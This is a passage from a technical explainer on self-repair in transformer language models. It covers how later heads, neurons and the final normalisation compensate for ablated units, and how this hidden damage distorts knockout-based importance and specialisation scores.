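The name movers directly contributed 2.52 to the margin and removing them reduced it by 0.28, so the hidden fraction is about 89%. A researcher with only the knockout result would conclude that these heads provide about a tenth of the margin, although their direct contribution is nearly as large as the whole margin.

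Gong and colleagues credit the eight backup heads with the compensation, but in the breakdown those heads account for only about half of it. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while the contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, from working against the right name to working slightly for it. Those 133 include the negative name movers, but the breakdown doesn't show how much of the change came from them.

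Another of their experiments also suggests that the backups account for only part of the compensation. They removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups couldn't respond. This caused a further drop of 0.57, about half of what one would expect from the backups' extra contribution. Presumably other parts of the network made up some of that loss.

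### Removing the backups too

Joint ablation exposes more of the damage than ablating parts one at a time. Gong and colleagues compared the effect of removing a set of heads all at once with the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

| Heads removed | Sum of single knockouts | Joint knockout | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
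| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

When either set is removed by itself, the damage is roughly the sum of the effects of knocking out its heads one at a time, so the first two rows show no sign that the heads depend on one another. When both sets are removed together, the damage is 1.9 times the sum of the single effects. For random sets of heads of the same size, the damage roughly matched the sum.

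Even when all 11 heads are knocked out together, about 58% of the damage stays hidden. The heads had a combined direct effect of 3.09 in the intact model, but removing them caused a drop of only 1.30. The model still got 71% of these sentences right without any of the heads that researchers had identified as moving the name, either regularly or as backups.

Wang and colleagues came across a similar pattern in the MLP layers, which they otherwise left alone. GPT-2 small performed the task well after they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but it couldn't perform the task when they knocked out all the later ones together. They didn't measure direct effects here, so the pattern could be due to redundancy, self-repair or both.

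Hidden damage can also put heads in the wrong order of importance. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the S-inhibition heads caused damage of 1.31, and removing the induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name in this task, caused damage of 1.34. Both figures are more than four times the damage from removing the three name movers, even though the name movers write the answer. Removing one arbitrary trio of heads also caused slightly more damage (0.30) than removing the name movers.

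To test whether the model compensates only when the name movers are removed completely, Gong and colleagues also turned them down gradually. With their output at three quarters of its normal strength, the margin fell by 0.08. It fell by 0.14 at half strength, 0.19 at a quarter, and 0.23 at zero (slightly less than in the main experiment). Comparing these losses with the corresponding share of the name movers' direct effect gives a hidden fraction between 87% and 91% at every strength. The damage therefore doesn't have to reach a threshold before the model begins to compensate.

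These are the most complete figures available for any one task, but they cover only one sentence pattern in one small network from 2019. Zero ablation may also inflate the hidden fraction. In another small model, Rushing and Nanda found heads that had been supporting the answer, yet zeroing their output could raise the answer's logit. These heads were in the last layer, where no later head or MLP layer could respond, so the increase came from the final normalisation step.

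The label "backup" describes these heads only on this task. On more general text, Rushing and Nanda found cases in which the backup heads moved names in the intact model. A head can therefore be a backup for one kind of sentence and in regular use for another, and a researcher who removed it after studying only the Mary-and-John sentences would miss this.

### Whole layers and factual recall

A larger model shows the same effect on a different task. McGrath and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family complete 1,209 prompts from a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the answer is "baseball". They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output at the last position of the prompt with outputs from other prompts. They then tracked the logit of the token that the intact model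 had ranked first.

In worked examples, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute much more, while most of the others hardly changed. When they ablated layer 18, for instance, layer 20 took over part of its contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

To measure the effect over all prompts, they added up the changes in direct effect across every attention and MLP layer after the ablated one, and called this sum the compensatory effect. If an attention layer had contributed 2 to the logit and the later layers together contributed 1.4 more after its removal, the compensatory effect would be 1.4 and the hidden fraction 70%. They found that later changes restored about 70% of the loss at the middle layers.

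McGrath and colleagues also report that compensation explains 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32. This percentage measures how closely the compensatory effect follows a straight-line relationship with the direct effect across prompts. It is not the share of the damage that the model hides, which is given by the slope of the line. If later layers restored exactly 10% of the direct effect on every prompt, compensation would explain 100% of the variance while 90% of the damage remained visible. The measured slopes were below 1 at every layer past the 13th, so on average some of the damage at those layers remained visible.

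The 70% is also not an average over the whole model. Ablating an early layer did a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect on the answer, so the hidden fraction doesn't apply to them. The last layers have a direct effect, but few layers come after them that could compensate. Compensation is strongest in the middle layers, which have a direct effect and still have much of the network after them.

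In most of the network, direct effect and damage were only weakly related, so ranking layers by knockout damage would give a different order from ranking them by what they contribute to the answer. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a network's more important components may also be the ones whose removal seems to do the least damage. The name movers in GPT-2 small fit that description, but the S-inhibition heads are also important and removing them does plenty of damage, so this is not a general rule.

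### Single heads on ordinary text

Researchers picked tasks about names and facts because they are easy to analyse, and removing a whole layer is a drastic cut. Rushing and Nanda asked whether self-repair also occurs when a single head is removed while the model reads ordinary text. They used a million tokens from The Pile, a large and varied text collection. For each head in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, they replaced its output with its output on unrelated text. They then compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the head's direct effect on that logit.

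Many heads, including some in the last layer, caused less damage when removed than their direct effects predicted. Rushing and Nanda found the same in other models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B. A typical head has a substantial direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so they also looked at the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and found self-repair there too, in many of the later layers. Self-repair also occurs outside sentences about Mary and John, and removing a single head is enough to produce it.

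Self-repair was usually incomplete. For most heads that showed it, ablation still left a small but noticeable loss when averaged over the text. Rushing and Nanda found little other regularity. They reject the idea that models repair the direct effects of all late heads by some fixed amount, such as 70%, because the amount varied widely between heads in the same layer.

The amount of self-repair after removing a given head also varied from token to token. In a plot of 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M, two heads showed self-repair on average, but individual tokens varied widely around that average. On some tokens, removing the head caused damage almost equal to its direct effect. On others, the repair was larger than the direct effect, so the model gave the correct token a higher logit without the head than with it.

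A third head, number 14 in layer 20, often had a sizeable direct effect, but this effect was not clearly related to what happened when Rushing and Nanda removed the head. They suggest that the model may repair the head's direct effect almost completely. If so, a knockout would reveal almost nothing about what the head writes, however many tokens a researcher averaged over.

### Why one percentage won't do

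A typical hidden fraction for language models is hard to state. Rushing and Nanda tried to summarise part of the self-repair as a share of direct effect, but the direct effect is close to zero on most tokens, and dividing by it gives absurd values.

Suppose a head contributes 2 to the right answer's logit on one token and only 0.01 on another. On the first, ablation lowers the logit by 1, so the repair is 1, or 50% of the direct effect. On the second, the logit rises by 0.09, so the repair is 0.1, or 1,000% of the direct effect. The average of the two percentages is 525%, whereas dividing the total repair by the total direct effect gives 55%. Only the second figure is a sensible summary of the head, because the first is dominated by a token to which the head contributes almost nothing.

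Rushing and Nanda dealt with this by keeping only the top 2% of tokens and limiting each fraction to between 0 and 100%. They acknowledge that, with these limits, an average of 30% could mean that the model repairs about a third of the loss everywhere, or that it repairs all of it in 30% of cases and none in the rest. Every knockout measurement would be somewhat too low in the first case, whereas in the second most would be right and some would miss the effect altogether.

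The three groups' figures also measure slightly different things. The 89% for the name movers is a ratio of two averages on a single kind of sentence, and it concerns the margin between two names. The 70% for Chinchilla concerns attention layers and the logit of the token the model ranked first. Rushing and Nanda tracked the correct next token on all sorts of text. To correct a knockout for hidden damage, a researcher would have to measure the direct effect of the unit being knocked out on the text being studied, rather than reuse any of these figures.

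Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about how this affects the search for the parts of a model that matter to a task. Most units contribute very little and a few contribute a great deal, so an important head should still stand out after losing a large fraction of its apparent effect. They worry more about borderline heads, and about narrow sets of text on which the repair might be complete or overshoot. The name movers show how serious the second problem can be. They had the largest direct effects on the task, but the repair hid 89% of their effect, which made them look only as important as three heads that nobody had singled out for any role. Researchers tend to use this kind of narrow, repetitive prompt because it makes a network easier to analyse.

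### Heads that may not be repaired, and newer models

Rushing and Nanda mention one possible exception, though only as an anecdote without figures. Previous-token heads and induction heads, which work as a pair to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, didn't seem to show self-repair. They guess that these jobs are so basic that the model has heads permanently dedicated to them.

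The observation is hard to interpret for previous-token heads because they mostly prepare input for other heads, so they have little direct effect for the model to repair. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their method captures only the repair of direct effects. It would not detect a later head replacing the missing input. The exception would be more informative for induction heads, which can write the answer themselves. It would also fit the small character-matching network, where redundancy among eight induction heads was enough to hide the damage.

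Larger and more recent models also seem to have more induction heads than they need. Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with between 160 million and 8 billion parameters. They gave each model random sequences of tokens that repeat once, so a model can predict the second half only by looking back at the first. They removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten others, which they chose using a method meant to find heads that become more important once the first four are gone.

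In all eight models, this reduced the log-probability of the repeated tokens more than removing the same four heads with ten random ones. The total reduction was 1.9 times as large in Pythia-160M, 2.9 times in Llama 3.1 8B and 22 times in Qwen2.5 7B. Removing the next ten induction heads, with no special method for choosing them, also did 1.8 to 6.9 times as much damage as the random choice.

So in each of these models the ability depends on more than the four heads that look most responsible for it, but the other heads may have been doing the same work all along or may have started only after the knockout. Gong and colleagues don't report direct effects for these models or the damage from removing each head alone, so we can't calculate the hidden fraction. The measured fractions come from GPT-2 small and a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, both far smaller than today's leading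 systems. They are too few and too different in method to show whether the hidden fraction grows with model size.

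## What produces the compensation?

If an ablation does less damage than the unit's direct effect, something later in the network has made up the difference. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that this can happen in two very different ways. The model has two units. The first outputs x, which in the intact network equals some number u that depends on the input. The second reads x and adds an output of its own, f, so the total is

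y = x + f

Suppose one unit outputs x, a second unit responds with f, and y is their sum. The paper describes two rules for f that leave y unchanged when ablation changes x from its normal value u to zero. Under erasure, f = −x, so the second unit always cancels the first and y is 0 either way. Under takeover, which the paper calls self-repair, f is 0 when x is u and u when x is 0, so y is u either way.

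Their takeover rule works like a switch. A unit could also take over gradually by supplying whatever is missing (f = u − x), but they don't discuss this rule. The table gives the second unit's output under each rule for u = 3, with the total in brackets.

| Rule for the second unit | First unit intact (x = 3) | At half strength (x = 1.5) | Ablated (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −3 (0) | −1.5 (0) | 0 (0) |
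| Takeover by a switch | 0 (3) | 3 (4.5) | 3 (3) |
| Gradual takeover | 0 (3) | 1.5 (3) | 3 (3) |

Under every rule, the first unit has a direct effect of 3 and ablating it does no damage, so the hidden fraction is 100%. The second unit's contribution also rises by 3 each time. But under takeover, the second unit replaces the 3 that the first unit was adding to the answer. Under erasure, the second unit was already cancelling that 3, so ablating the first unit takes nothing from the answer, and "repair" is the wrong word for the rise.

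McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in their Chinchilla model. The response of attention layer 20 to the removal of layer 18 looks like takeover. Many late MLP layers lowered the logit of the model's top-ranked token, but lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was removed. The 70% figure for the middle layers combines both effects.

Attention layers contributed more than MLP layers to the response when early layers were ablated. By layer 22, MLP layers contributed more, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less. Compensation also followed the direct effect most closely at layer 23, so other layers replaced very little of the lost contribution in the clearest case of the Hydra effect.

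### Units that cancel earlier output

Erasure is usually partial in real models. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early unit that adds x to a logit and a later unit that takes this output as input and adds −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. Zero-ablating the early unit also reduces the later unit's contribution to zero, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The early unit's direct effect was x, so the ablation hides 70% of it. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

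With x = 2, the early unit writes 2 and the later unit cancels 1.4 of it, so knocking out the early unit lowers the answer by 0.6. That is all the early unit added to the answer, so it would be odd to call 0.6 an underestimate. The direct effect of 2 is just as real, but it measures what the early unit writes before the later unit cancels part of it.

A later unit can compensate for the ablation of an earlier one only if it responds to the earlier unit. Two units can also push a logit in opposite directions because a third unit drives both. In that case, ablating the first leaves the second pushing as hard as before, so there is no compensation.

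Rushing and Nanda looked for the erasure inside MLP layers. In Pythia-160M they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer, picked the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most, and found the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron's direct effect was usually negative before the ablation and less negative afterwards. Yet the layer as a whole almost always supported the correct token, so looking only at whole layers would have missed the erasure.

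A few neurons can do a lot of the compensating. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases studied. Rushing and Nanda sorted the neurons by how much they compensated, and in a layer that size some neuron will always come out well ahead, which makes this result less impressive. They suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer changed a little, in both directions, and that these changes largely cancelled out, so the top few neurons can together compensate for more than the whole layer does. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was typically an erasing neuron.

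There is also no fixed set of repair neurons. When Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each token, no neuron made the list for more than 16% of tokens.

Attention heads can cancel earlier output too. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small suppresses the token that the model is currently predicting. This head is one of the two negative name movers in the task about Mary and John. In the intact model, the name movers promote "Mary" and this head pushes it back down. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the head has less to suppress, and the margin falls by less than the name movers' direct effect.

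This explains part of the backup behaviour on that task without any head taking over another's function. It also helps explain why Gong and colleagues found that about half of the compensation came from outside the eight known backup heads. The suppression head is an obvious candidate for the source of much of that half.

### The normalisation step

Rushing and Nanda froze all the later heads and MLP layers so that only the final normalisation could respond, and a significant part of the lost logit still came back. They had expected the later heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of the compensation.

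The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers work in parallel, so that only the normalisation comes after it. Write T for the sum of all contributions to the answer before normalisation, and σ for the divisor:

logit = T / σ

The ablation changes T by an amount d and the divisor from σ to σ′:

new logit = (T + d) / σ′

Direct effects use the old divisor, so the change in the head's direct effect is d/σ. If r = σ/σ′, the new logit is r times the sum of the old logit and this change. Subtracting the old logit gives

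change in logit = (r − 1) × old logit + r × change in direct effect

The last term is the expected loss, slightly rescaled. The first is a bonus that depends on the whole logit, including the other units' contributions.

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that r = 1.02. The bonus is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the loss is 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The hidden fraction is 58%, although no other unit has changed its output. With a starting logit of 1 and the same head and r, the logit would fall by 0.49, and almost nothing would be hidden. Normalisation therefore hides most when the rest of the model already gives the answer a high logit. If r is above about 1.034 in the first example, the bonus is larger than the loss and the logit rises. This is how zeroing a useful head in the last layer can seem to help the model.

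The hidden fraction also depends on the metric. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 5, which the head doesn't affect. The same 2% boost raises that logit to 5.1, so the margin between the two tokens falls by 0.31. The hidden fraction is 58% for the answer's logit but only 38% for the margin.

The divisor shrinks because it is proportional to the length of the final vector, and a useful head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of that vector. If the vector has length 50 and the head's output has length 1 in exactly the same direction, removing the output reduces the length to 49, and r is about 1.02. If the output is at right angles to the rest of the vector, the length drops only to 49.99. When a head has a high direct effect, other units usually support the same token, so it makes sense that the vector gets noticeably shorter.

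Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio r was above 1 on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

They estimated the overall size of the effect by subtracting the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair, and attributing the remainder to normalisation. Averaged over the top tokens for each head, this remainder was roughly 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers of most of the models they tested. Because they capped each token's value, this average has the ambiguity described earlier, and they recommend treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

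Their paper also describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the model makes up 0.6 of it, 0.3 of that might come from normalisation. Normalisation would then account for 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair. Reading the 30% as a share of the direct effect seems safer, because their calculation divides by the direct effect.

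### Counterweights and the dose of an ablation

A single knockout can't show whether a second unit switches on when the first fails or always responds in proportion to the first unit's loss. In the table above, both mechanisms give the same results when the first unit is intact and when it is ablated. They differ only when the first unit is at half strength, where the switch overshoots.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied how much of the earlier unit's signal they removed. They placed each intervention on the scale introduced earlier, where +1 is the unit's normal activation, 0 removes its signal and −1 is its activation on the opposite statement. They call the position on this scale the dose. If a unit has activation a on the statement in question and a′ on its partner, and an experimenter sets it to v, then

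dose = 2 × (m − v) / (a′ − a), where m is the midpoint of a and a′

In the earlier example, the neuron's activation was 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation gives it a dose of 2 × (3 − 0) / (2 − 4) = −3, well past the value for the false statement.

Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but the dose for a single pair can be far from 0 because the formula divides by the difference between the two activations. When that difference is small, the dose is large, and its magnitude reached 5.1 in their data. Resampling from a balanced pool of true and false statements gives a roughly equal chance of a dose near +1, which changes nothing, or near −1, which reverses the signal.

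Their central claim is that a later unit's contribution to the answer is a straight-line function of the dose:

contribution = own + γ × dose

The constant, *own*, is what the unit contributes when the earlier signal is gone. The slope γ measures how the unit's contribution changes with that signal. If γ is positive, the unit passes the signal on and is called a relay. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more as the signal weakens and is called a counterweight. The paper explains self-repair as the effect of counterweights.

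For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B works against the earlier neurons whether they signal the right verdict or the wrong one. Its fitted line, averaged over true and false statements, has a constant of −0.195 and a slope of −0.653. The neuron lowers the margin for the right verdict by about 0.85 in the intact model and by about 0.2 at dose 0. At dose −1, where the earlier neurons signal the wrong verdict, it raises the margin by about 0.46.

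### How good is the evidence for a straight line?

Ahmad and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models judge whether statements were true or false. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict, and they set these neurons to different doses. To measure a later unit's contribution, they replaced its activation with the one it would have on the partner statement under the matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin between "true" and "false" disappeared.

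They tested 81 later directions (single neurons and directions within heads or MLP layers), and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model.

The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted the new results reasonably well. Joining the neighbouring measured points predicted them better than the fitted line did, so there is some real curvature. Beyond −1 the responses level off and the line no longer fits. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

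The points are also averages over several hundred pairs of statements, so a unit that switched on sharply, but at a different dose for each pair, could produce a smooth average. The line makes a shared switching point unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about what happens on any one statement.

Ahmad and colleagues chose these directions because the tokens each one promotes or suppresses include words for truth or falsity, such as "lie" or "correct". They say the ratio of 52 to 16 applies only to this selection. We can't use it to estimate how common counterweights are among all the units of a model. It also comes from one task, with the answer read at a single token.

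They also tried the method on GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task, where other researchers had already chosen the heads. They gave two of the three name movers different doses of values from the same sentence with the names swapped. Of the ten task heads that come late enough to respond, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. The slopes of all the backup name movers they could test add up to only about −0.32.

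One of the seven was the third regular name mover, which contributed more when the signal in the other two weakened. Heads with the same function can apparently compensate for one another.

The second negative name mover didn't fit, because its response fell and then rose. It appeared to depend on the name movers mainly through the first suppression head. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled that head as well, the response became nearly straight. This supports their account, though less strongly than if they had predicted the exception in advance.

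Some independent evidence supports a proportional response. When Gong and colleagues gradually turned down the name movers, the hidden fraction stayed about the same at every strength. If compensation switched on at the same point for all sentences, that fraction would have jumped. McGrath and colleagues also describe the effects in Chinchilla as approximately linear.

However, a negative slope doesn't show that a unit opposes the answer in the intact network. In the toy model, erasure (−x) and gradual takeover (u − x) have the same slope and differ only in the constant. Calling both counterweights hides the difference between cancelling an output and replacing it. One direction in a Mistral attention head has a constant of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it already supports the right verdict by 0.22 in the intact model, and that support rises to 0.30 at dose 0. The backup name movers look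 similar in the breakdown by Gong and colleagues, where they already supported the right name before the knockout. Released opposition fits the suppression head much better than it fits the backup name movers.

Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results don't rule out a true standby unit, which has almost no slope in the intact model and starts working only after an ablation.

### Why 4.5% and 30% can both be right

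Ahmad and colleagues considered whether normalisation could explain their results. If only the divisor changed, it would multiply every later unit's contribution by the same positive factor. A unit that lowered the margin could not start to raise it, but many units did. For one prominent neuron in each of three models, they calculated how much of the change in its contribution the divisor could explain. The largest share was 4.5%, at an extreme dose of −7, and at −1 it was never more than 0.6%. In half of the cases they list, normalisation would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the observed change.

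This doesn't contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because the percentages measure different things. Rushing and Nanda measured how much of a head's direct effect normalisation returns to the answer's logit, mostly by rescaling the entire logit. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much normalisation changes one later neuron's contribution, which is only a small part of the logit. With r = 1.02, a logit of 15 gains 0.30, while a neuron's contribution of −0.40 becomes −0.408.

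The interventions also differ. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector and shrinks the divisor. Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced a neuron's activation with its value for the opposite statement, or with a more extreme value, which need not shorten the vector. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the vector grew longer as the replacement values became more extreme, so the divisor grew too.

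Ahmad and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict the earlier one, and that studies that delete units should still control for normalisation. The 4.5% is the maximum for three hand-picked neurons, so it isn't an estimate of self-repair in general.

Normalisation can't explain everything that happens under deletion either. In the name-mover experiment by Gong and colleagues, the name movers contributed 2.52 of a margin of 2.57, leaving 0.05 for everything else combined. After they were deleted, the margin was still 2.29. If only the divisor had changed, r would have to be about 46 to produce that margin. Ratios near 1.02 are far too small, so the other units' outputs must have changed too.

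### Why would training produce this?

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the margin fell by only 5%. They suggested dropout as the cause when they first found the backup heads. A network trained with dropout might well learn to cope with missing parts.

Dropout seems to make transformers easier to prune. *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) trained translation models with dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and found fewer unimportant components at the lower rates. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) dropped whole layers during training. Language models trained with more layer dropping performed better after many layers were permanently removed. But redundancy could explain both results without any later unit changing its contribution.

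McGrath and colleagues trained the Chinchilla model without any dropout of neurons or layers, and it still compensates. This is the main evidence against dropout as the cause, and they say it disproves the hypothesis. It shows that compensation doesn't require dropout, but dropout may still add to compensation in models that use it, perhaps including GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues find the effect puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so the ability to do without one looks like a waste of parameters. They speculate that training sometimes damages parts of a network, and that a network benefits if it can keep working despite the damage. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. Supporting it would require evidence that such damage occurs often enough to matter, which they don't offer.

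Compensation is less puzzling if much of it comes from units that cancel part of an earlier unit's output. Such units are active on ordinary inputs, so they may be useful there, and the resistance to ablation would be a by-product. The purpose of the cancelling is unclear, though McGrath and colleagues suggest it may adjust the model's confidence. Ahmad and colleagues found the same neurons responding in the same way in the base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, so the cancelling begins before the final stage of training.

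Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour another explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer receives a draft of the final prediction and reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do a job such as copying a name. The first one to do it adds output to the running sum that stops later heads from repeating it. If someone ablates that head, a later head reads a running sum without that output and does the job instead.

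They tested part of this idea by adding a head's output to its own input. Some heads then contributed less, and for one head in GPT-2 Medium the reduction grew with the amount they added. Presumably such a head would also contribute less if another head had written the same output. Other heads contributed more, so this isn't a general rule.

They also gave the backup name movers the running sum that the regular name movers read, and the backups started copying names. This fits the hypothesis, but the intervention is drastic because it amounts to zero-ablating all the heads and MLP layers in between.

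The backups' ordinary behaviour also fits fairly well, because they look more like a mixed group of copying heads than a set of spares. Wang and colleagues found that, in the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

Iterative inference would also explain the counterweights. If each layer corrects the current estimate, its contribution should shrink as the estimate improves and grow when an earlier contribution is missing, which gives a negative slope.

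The hypothesis works less well for tasks that need several steps in a fixed order. Rushing and Nanda point to the S-inhibition heads, whose output is useful only because later heads read it, and to previous-token and induction heads, which didn't seem to be repaired. Gong and colleagues have since looked for repair in tests on name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and the heads that detect duplicate names. They ablated a group of heads, then held one other head at its output from the intact model, and counted any further loss as that head's share of the repair. In 11 of 12 tests, covering all four groups, their score for how much more a head mattered after the ablation was positively correlated with its share of the repair. The correlation doesn't measure how much repair there was, but it is a reason to doubt that induction heads are exempt from repair.

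Some self-repair may be an artefact of the experiment. An ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce and that training never prepared it for. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, but changed their minds when they found the normalisation effect. They think other cases may also be uninteresting side effects of unusual activations.

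This explanation can't easily account for the results of Ahmad and colleagues at doses between +1 and −1. At those doses, the altered neurons stayed between two values that they take on real statements, and later units still compensated. But the combination of activations may still have been unnatural, because the rest of the network was processing a true statement while one or two neurons had activations suited to a false one.

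## What does hidden damage do to a specialisation score?

A specialisation score divides the difference between the damages on two tasks by their sum, so it doesn't change if the network hides the same fraction of the damage on both. If the network hides different fractions, the score can change a lot and even switch sign.

Suppose a unit contributes 4 logits to the answer on task A and 1 logit on task B. If ablating the unit removed both contributions in full, the score would be (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. The last column of the table adds a noise floor of 0.2 to each damage value.

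| Illustration | Damage on A | Damage on B | Score | Score with noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 70% hidden on both tasks | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 97% hidden on both tasks | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 90% hidden on A, nothing on B | 0.4 | 1 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 90% hidden on B, nothing on A | 4 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Everything hidden on both tasks | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

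The score depends only on the ratio of the two damages. If that ratio is R, the score is (R − 1) / (R + 1), and

R = (contribution to A / contribution to B) × (1 − hidden fraction on A) / (1 − hidden fraction on B)

With 70% of the damage hidden on both tasks, the second factor is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so R stays at 4. With 90% hidden on A and none on B, the factor is 0.1 and R falls to 0.4. The unit then looks moderately specialised for B, although it contributes four times as much to A. With still none hidden on B, R falls below 1 and the apparent preference switches to B once more than 75% is hidden on A.

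A gap of a few percentage points between the hidden fractions changes the score more when both fractions are high. Hiding 10% of the damage on A and 5% on B lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.58. Hiding 95% on A and 90% on B lowers it to 0.33, because the share still visible on A (5%) is then only half the share visible on B (10%).

Even an unchanged score of 0.6 can lead to a wrong conclusion if a researcher also applies a damage threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 logits, the unit would count as relevant to both tasks if no damage were hidden. With 70% hidden on both tasks, the measured damage is above the threshold on A (1.2) but below it on B (0.3), so the unit would count as relevant only to A. With a threshold of 2 logits, it would count as relevant to neither.

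The bottom row of the table can arise when two identical units each fully compensate for the other's removal. Removing either one does no damage on either task, so the score is 0 / 0. Mueller notes that the problem also affects neurons with strongly correlated effects but different roles. If the second unit compensates for the first only on task A, removing the first does 0 damage on task A and 1 on task B, and the score is −1. The first unit then looks like a perfect specialist for task B, even though it contributes more to task A.

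### Noise and the missing denominator

A noise floor appears when a researcher measures damage by a quantity that can't be negative, such as the absolute change in a logit or a distance between two sets of output probabilities. Every random disturbance then counts as damage. A floor of 0.2 on each task cancels out in the top of the fraction but adds 0.4 to the bottom, which pulls every score towards zero:

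score with floor = score without floor × total damage / (total damage + 0.4)

Hiding the same proportion of damage on both tasks leaves the noiseless score unchanged but shrinks the total damage, so the same floor lowers the measured score more. With 97% of the damage hidden, a unit with a true score of 0.6 scores 0.16. Two units that compensate completely for each other would both score 0, and a researcher would probably call them unspecialised.

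If the measure can be negative, noise scatters the scores in both directions. With an error of up to 0.2 either way on each task, the unhidden example could score from 0.52 to 0.68. With 70% of the effect hidden on both tasks, the range widens to 0.33–0.87. Overcompensation can also push a score outside its normal limits. If removing the unit raises the answer's logit by 0.2 on B and lowers it by 4 on A, the formula gives 1.11, which has no sensible interpretation.

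### Is the hidden fraction likely to be the same on both tasks?

There is little reason to expect self-repair to hide the same fraction of the damage on both tasks. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied from token to token for the same head, and the two tasks use different sets of tokens. Averaging over many examples would remove random variation, but not any systematic difference between the tasks.

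The final normalisation step can make damage differ systematically between tasks. In the earlier example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 did damage of 0.21 when the answer's logit was 15, and 0.49 when it was 1. If these two cases are different tasks, the head contributes equally to both and should score zero. But its knockout score is (0.21 − 0.49) / (0.21 + 0.49) = −0.4, so it appears to specialise in the task where the answer has the lower logit.

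On sentences about Mary and John, compensation in GPT-2 small hid about 89% of the name movers' direct effect. A hidden fraction above 75% on one task is therefore realistic, but we can't infer from that measurement how much the fraction usually differs between two tasks.

Whether the altered score is wrong also depends on which of two mechanisms produced it, and the knockout gives −0.43 for both. If a later unit cancels 90% of the ablated unit's output on task A in the intact network, the ablated unit's net contribution there is 0.4 on A and 1 on B, and −0.43 describes it correctly. If another unit takes over only after the ablation, −0.43 describes the damaged network.

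### Does unequal importance protect the score?

Rushing and Nanda expect important heads to stand out despite self-repair, because some heads matter far more than others and a search for the relevant parts only requires a yes or no for each. This argument works fairly well for a ranking. Suppose one head contributes 3 logits to task A and another contributes 0.2. If self-repair hides 90% of the first head's effect and none of the second's, the measured damage is 0.3 and 0.2 logits. The first head still ranks higher because its effect was fifteen times larger and self-repair reduced it only tenfold.

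But the first head's lead over the second on task A doesn't protect its specialisation score, which compares its own contributions to the two tasks. If it also contributes 1 logit to task B, and none of that is hidden, its score falls from 0.5 to −0.54. It still ranks above the second head on task A but now appears to specialise in B. A large gap between the head's own contributions to the two tasks would protect the score. If they were in the ratio 99 to 1, hiding 90% of the contribution to A alone would lower the score only from 0.98 to 0.82.

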